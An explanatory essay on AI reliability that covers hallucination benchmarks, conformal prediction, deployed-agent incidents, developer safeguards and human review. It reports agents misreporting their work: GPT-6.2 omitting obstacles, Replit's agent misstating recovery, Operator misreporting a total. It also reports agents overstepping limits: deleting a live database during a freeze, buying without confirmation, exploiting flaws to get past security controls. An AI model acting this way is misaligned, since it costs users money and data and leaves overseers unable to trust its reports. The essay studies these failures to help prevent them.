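The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that already penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In effect, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so a model can expect to gain by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. At the test's launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026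 the top score was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including those where the model declined to answer. Artificial Analysis reported the first three of these rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the last in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

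| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |

This is a very wide spread for leading models. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so their ordinary accuracy is the same. With a rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so 28% of its answers are wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 questions, so about 3% of its answers are wrong.

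The spread is also evidence that grading doesn't fully explain hallucination. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same public tests, yet their models differ greatly in how often they decline questions they can't answer correctly. Developers can evidently get a model to decline far more often.

However, the hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve this by declining nearly every question, including ones it would have got right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 73%. A model with 20% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 40% would have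 a lower rate than Claude Fable 5.1 but would answer more of the questions wrongly, 32%.

About 26% of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to rely on them. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, the same answers would score 67 − 72 = −5, slightly worse than declining every question. This comparison is a little unfair, since the model might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty. The test also uses hard factual questions, so these rates don't measure how often the same models would guess about a routine refund.

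### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use a model's confidence to produce a list of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the correct one, whatever the quality of the model. Suppose an airline wants to sort requests into categories and has 99 past requests with known categories. It gives each past request a score that is higher the less confident the model was in the correct category, and uses the 90th-lowest score as the cutoff. For a new request, the system lists every category whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new request is the same kind of case as the old ones, the score for its correct category is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the list has at least a 90% chance of including that category.

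The airline could let the system act when the list contains one category and call a person when it contains several or none. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all requests, so it doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on the ones the system acts on. Out of 1,000 requests, about 100 may get a list that leaves out the correct category. If the system acts on 500 requests, including all 100 of those, it will be wrong on 20% of the 500. To limit errors among the requests the system acts on, the airline has to use a method designed for that or test those requests separately.

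The guarantee also requires the old and new requests to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new fare rule or a surge in storm cancellations would break this assumption, and the system might give no sign of it. Conformal methods share this weakness with ordinary testing.

### Failures the user doesn't hear about

An agent that gets stuck can help its user by saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls these omissions "blocker deception". A summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes the obstacles as known, so better confidence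 estimates alone wouldn't solve the problem.

In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) passes on a news report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't specify what the model was compared with and that the sources don't give a cause. To see why a doubling would still matter, suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs correctly and gets stuck on the other ten.

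| Obstacles the agent leaves out | Jobs it reports as done | Of these, not really done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0% |
| One in five | 92 | 2.2% |
| Two in five | 94 | 4.3% |

The agent is 90% accurate in every row. In the first row, its user can rely on every job it reports as done, while in the last row about one in 23 of those jobs actually failed. The agent also appears to get more work done as its reports get worse, so a manager who counted jobs reported as done would prefer the least honest version.

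One possible cause follows from the guessing argument. If training gives no credit for reporting an obstacle, and a grader sometimes accepts incomplete work, a model will score better by not mentioning the obstacle. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2. DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, rewarded their proof-writing model for admitting errors.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company can also check an agent's final report without relying on the agent's own account. The software that runs the agent's tools records problems such as a missing file or a failed test, and an ordinary program can compare that record with the report. This catches only recorded problems, so it wouldn't reveal that an agent had replaced missing sales figures with invented ones.

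## What deployed systems and their users show

OpenAI found the omissions in GPT-6.2's reports because it tested for them. People mostly learn of failures in ordinary use when someone loses data or money, or when a journalist investigates. Evidence from deployed systems is therefore much patchier than evidence from experiments, but it covers things that experiments tend to leave out, such as badly protected databases and bored reviewers.

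### Three well-known incidents

Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with three incidents in which agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments failed in use.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, and he recovered the data himself.

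The freeze evidently didn't stop the agent from issuing commands. There was no barrier between the development database and the live one, which would have protected the live records whatever the agent did. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of the two databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent said it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

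The *Operator System Card* lists "confirmation prompts before critical actions" as a safeguard for OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. But in a Washington Post column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to grocery sites for it, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards, and walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, although it had already seen some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. The bill came to $31.43 with the tip and fees, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported a total of $19.68.

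OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the safeguard worked only if the model generated a confirmation request. A stronger safeguard would have used ordinary software to block every payment until Fowler clicked a button.

New York City released a chatbot in 2023 to explain local rules, but its advice could have led business owners to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that when journalists tested it in 2024, it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city had apparently not tested it well enough on questions with known answers, and a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* criticised the city for releasing unproven software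 "without oversight".

The city later added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. That is a weak safeguard, because people who ask about the law usually can't tell when an answer is wrong. A new mayor called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

| System | What failed | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Deleted live data, then wrongly said it couldn't be restored | Separation of development and live databases |
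| Operator | Bought eggs when asked only to find them | A payment block outside the model's control |
| New York's chatbot | Gave illegal advice | Adequate testing before release |

These incidents don't show whether the failures were random. The chatbot kept giving wrong answers after the first reports, so some of its errors may have been as repeatable as System A's. Replit's agent may have deleted the database during a task that it would have done correctly nine times out of ten, or 999 times out of 1,000.

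### Incidents reported later in 2026

Newer agents can also get past existing barriers. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), a software reliability engineer, discusses a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference about how its agents' unexpected behaviour had caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hochstein's account implies that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls while pursuing their goals. This case is better documented than most because OpenAI described it publicly.

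A potentially far more serious case came to light in September 2026. *The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026) relays a CNN story about the US military during the war with Iran that spring. A chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts to produce a report that wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes were in the air and a boarding party was ready when officials realised that AI had generated the report.

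Churchill says that nothing tested the claim before it became an operational plan. Requiring confirmation from an independent source could have stopped it much sooner. Churchill also says that such failures come to light only after the fact, but in this case officials called off the boarding in time.

Other reports rest on much weaker evidence. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* repeats a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project. Its only cited source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the claim is true, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, far too fast for someone watching the screen to save many of them.

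Some reports blame AI for things it didn't do. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole edited second season of a reality show. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) said that hundreds of days of work were lost and that AI's role was disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show, a backup had failed, and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

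Incident databases can repeat such mistakes. The AI-generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in the number looking large. Even if every case is genuine, the count is little help in judging reliability without the number of jobs that agents completed. Agents caused damage about once in 5,300 jobs if the 188 cases came from a million jobs, but only about once in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

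The number of failures is just as uncertain. Companies have reasons to keep their accidents quiet, reporters are more likely to cover a deleted database than a slightly wrong invoice, and errors that nobody notices go unreported. Reported incidents are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure can happen and that a particular safeguard would have helped, but they can't show whether agents are becoming more or less reliable.

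### What users worry about

Surveys reach people whose problems never make the news. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. It asked what they wanted from AI, and later whether AI might develop in a way that went against those hopes or their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could count towards several.

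Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category covered invented facts, fake citations and having to check so much that AI stops being useful. The question didn't mention errors, so respondents brought them up unprompted. It also asked how AI might develop, which may have led some respondents to talk about the future instead of the mistakes they already deal with.

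People mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern, but for many it was one worry among several, and concern about jobs was a stronger predictor of a negative view of AI.

In a separate count of everything people discussed at length in the interview, 37% said that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, including 29% who had experienced or seen this themselves. 22% said that AI helps them decide. Of five comparisons between a benefit and a harm, this was the only one in which more people mentioned the harm. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability firsthand, but lawyers were also the most likely to report better decisions.

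The sample leaves out people who don't use Claude, including anyone who gave up on it because of its mistakes, so it may understate the problem, though heavy users have more chances to run into errors. The sorting of responses was also rough. For example, one American's complaint that an assistant that is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax" appears under misinformation rather than unreliability.

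### How companies limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports what developers do about unreliability. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that have agents in use and a survey of 306 people who build agents, concentrating on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

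Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. Short runs make sense because errors compound over a long task. Distrust is not the only reason for them, since the teams also mentioned the difficulty of the problems and the need for quick responses.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system) with strict automatic checks on its work. Some agents could read live systems but not change them, a restriction that would have prevented the damage at Replit. Others worked only for the company's own employees, who could spot a mistake before it reached a customer.

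Of the 31 people who answered a question about how they evaluate their agents, 74% said that humans check the outputs. With so few answers, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, partly because feedback on many jobs comes slowly. For example, a team that automates insurance approvals may learn about a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or money is lost.

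Fourteen of the 20 teams used their models without any extra training, and 17 relied on leading commercial models, which cost little compared with an expert's time. Some kept older models running because a newer one had broken their agent. Two-thirds of the survey respondents could wait minutes or longer for an answer, which leaves time for voting or repeated checks.

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in development. This claim rests on the 38% who put "core technical performance" first, a category that also includes robustness and the ability to serve more users. Their respondents came largely from AI events, an online course and the researchers' own contacts. The focus on deployed systems also leaves out projects that failed before release. The answers date from 2025, and companies may well give today's stronger agents more freedom. The study is better evidence of how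 developers make agents usable than of how common each practice is.

### The ironies of automation

If most of these systems depend on people to catch errors, their reliability depends on how well people do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

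People are bad at monitoring automated systems and at taking over from them. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and once the work is automated, operators get practice only in emergencies, which are harder than normal work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because the operators so rarely have to step in.

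Hochstein expects the same trouble with AI agents that respond to computer outages. One proposal is to let agents handle outages and call an engineer only when they get stuck. Hochstein worries that the agents will make a complicated outage worse by trying to fix it first. The engineer would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. This is a forecast, but an agent that misreports its own work, as Replit's did, would make the engineer's job even harder.

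John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its performance justifies, and they give up its benefits when they trust it too little. Lee and See called the match between a person's trust and a system's ability "calibration". They also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with real differences in ability. A programmer who trusts an agent equally with a spelling fix and a database migration has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average.

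### How often reviewers miss errors, and what review costs

Experience with AI doesn't reliably protect people from its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors could consult a chatbot's recommendations, but for half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, and the others scored about 85%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The study was small, and its chatbot made errors in half the altered group's cases, a far higher rate than anyone would accept from a real product.

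Checking also takes time, and people may misjudge how much. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold.

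Survey answers about time savings still call for caution because they can differ from measured savings. Half the people in Anthropic's study said that AI saves time, while 18% to 19% worried about losing time, partly to checking. Some of those who reported saving time may be mistaken.

### Why a better system may get worse checks

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for certain objects in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

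This can happen even to a reviewer who never gets tired. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Scores for good outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and scores for wrong outputs follow one with an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects everything above a cutoff. If a missed error costs ten times as much as rejecting a good output, and a share e of the outputs is wrong, the cutoff with the lowest average cost is:

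1 + ½ ln((1 − e)/(10e))

As errors become rarer, a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be a good one. The best policy is then to require stronger signs of error before rejecting an output, which lets a larger share of the errors through.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer misses | Good outputs rejected | Errors that get through, per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 17% | about 1,460 |
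| 1% | 56% | 1.6% | about 560 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.05% | about 90 |

The system in the last row makes 100 times fewer errors than the one in the first, but only about 16 times fewer errors get past review. Users are still better off with the better system, but by much less than its error rate suggests. The benefit could shrink further if reviewers get bored. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, 1% of all outputs are wrong after review. If a new system is wrong 1% of the time but the reviewer stops paying attention and catches nothing, 1% of outputs are still wrong.

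Finding each error also takes longer as errors become rarer. At five minutes per check, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error every 50 minutes on average when 10% of outputs are wrong, and every 83 hours when 0.1% are.

Companies can send reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong, so that errors are less rare in what they check. In two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a second model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and eight of them are among the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence. Those 100 have an error rate of 8%, compared with 1% overall, and checking them takes a tenth of the work of checking everything. Reviewers see the other two errors only if they are in the random sample. This method works only if confidence scores distinguish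 right answers from wrong ones, and the Princeton tests found little progress in that ability.

A company can also plant known errors among the outputs, as airport software does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This keeps reviewers alert and measures how many errors they catch. If they find 70 of 100 planted errors, the company knows not to assume they catch 99% of real ones, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.
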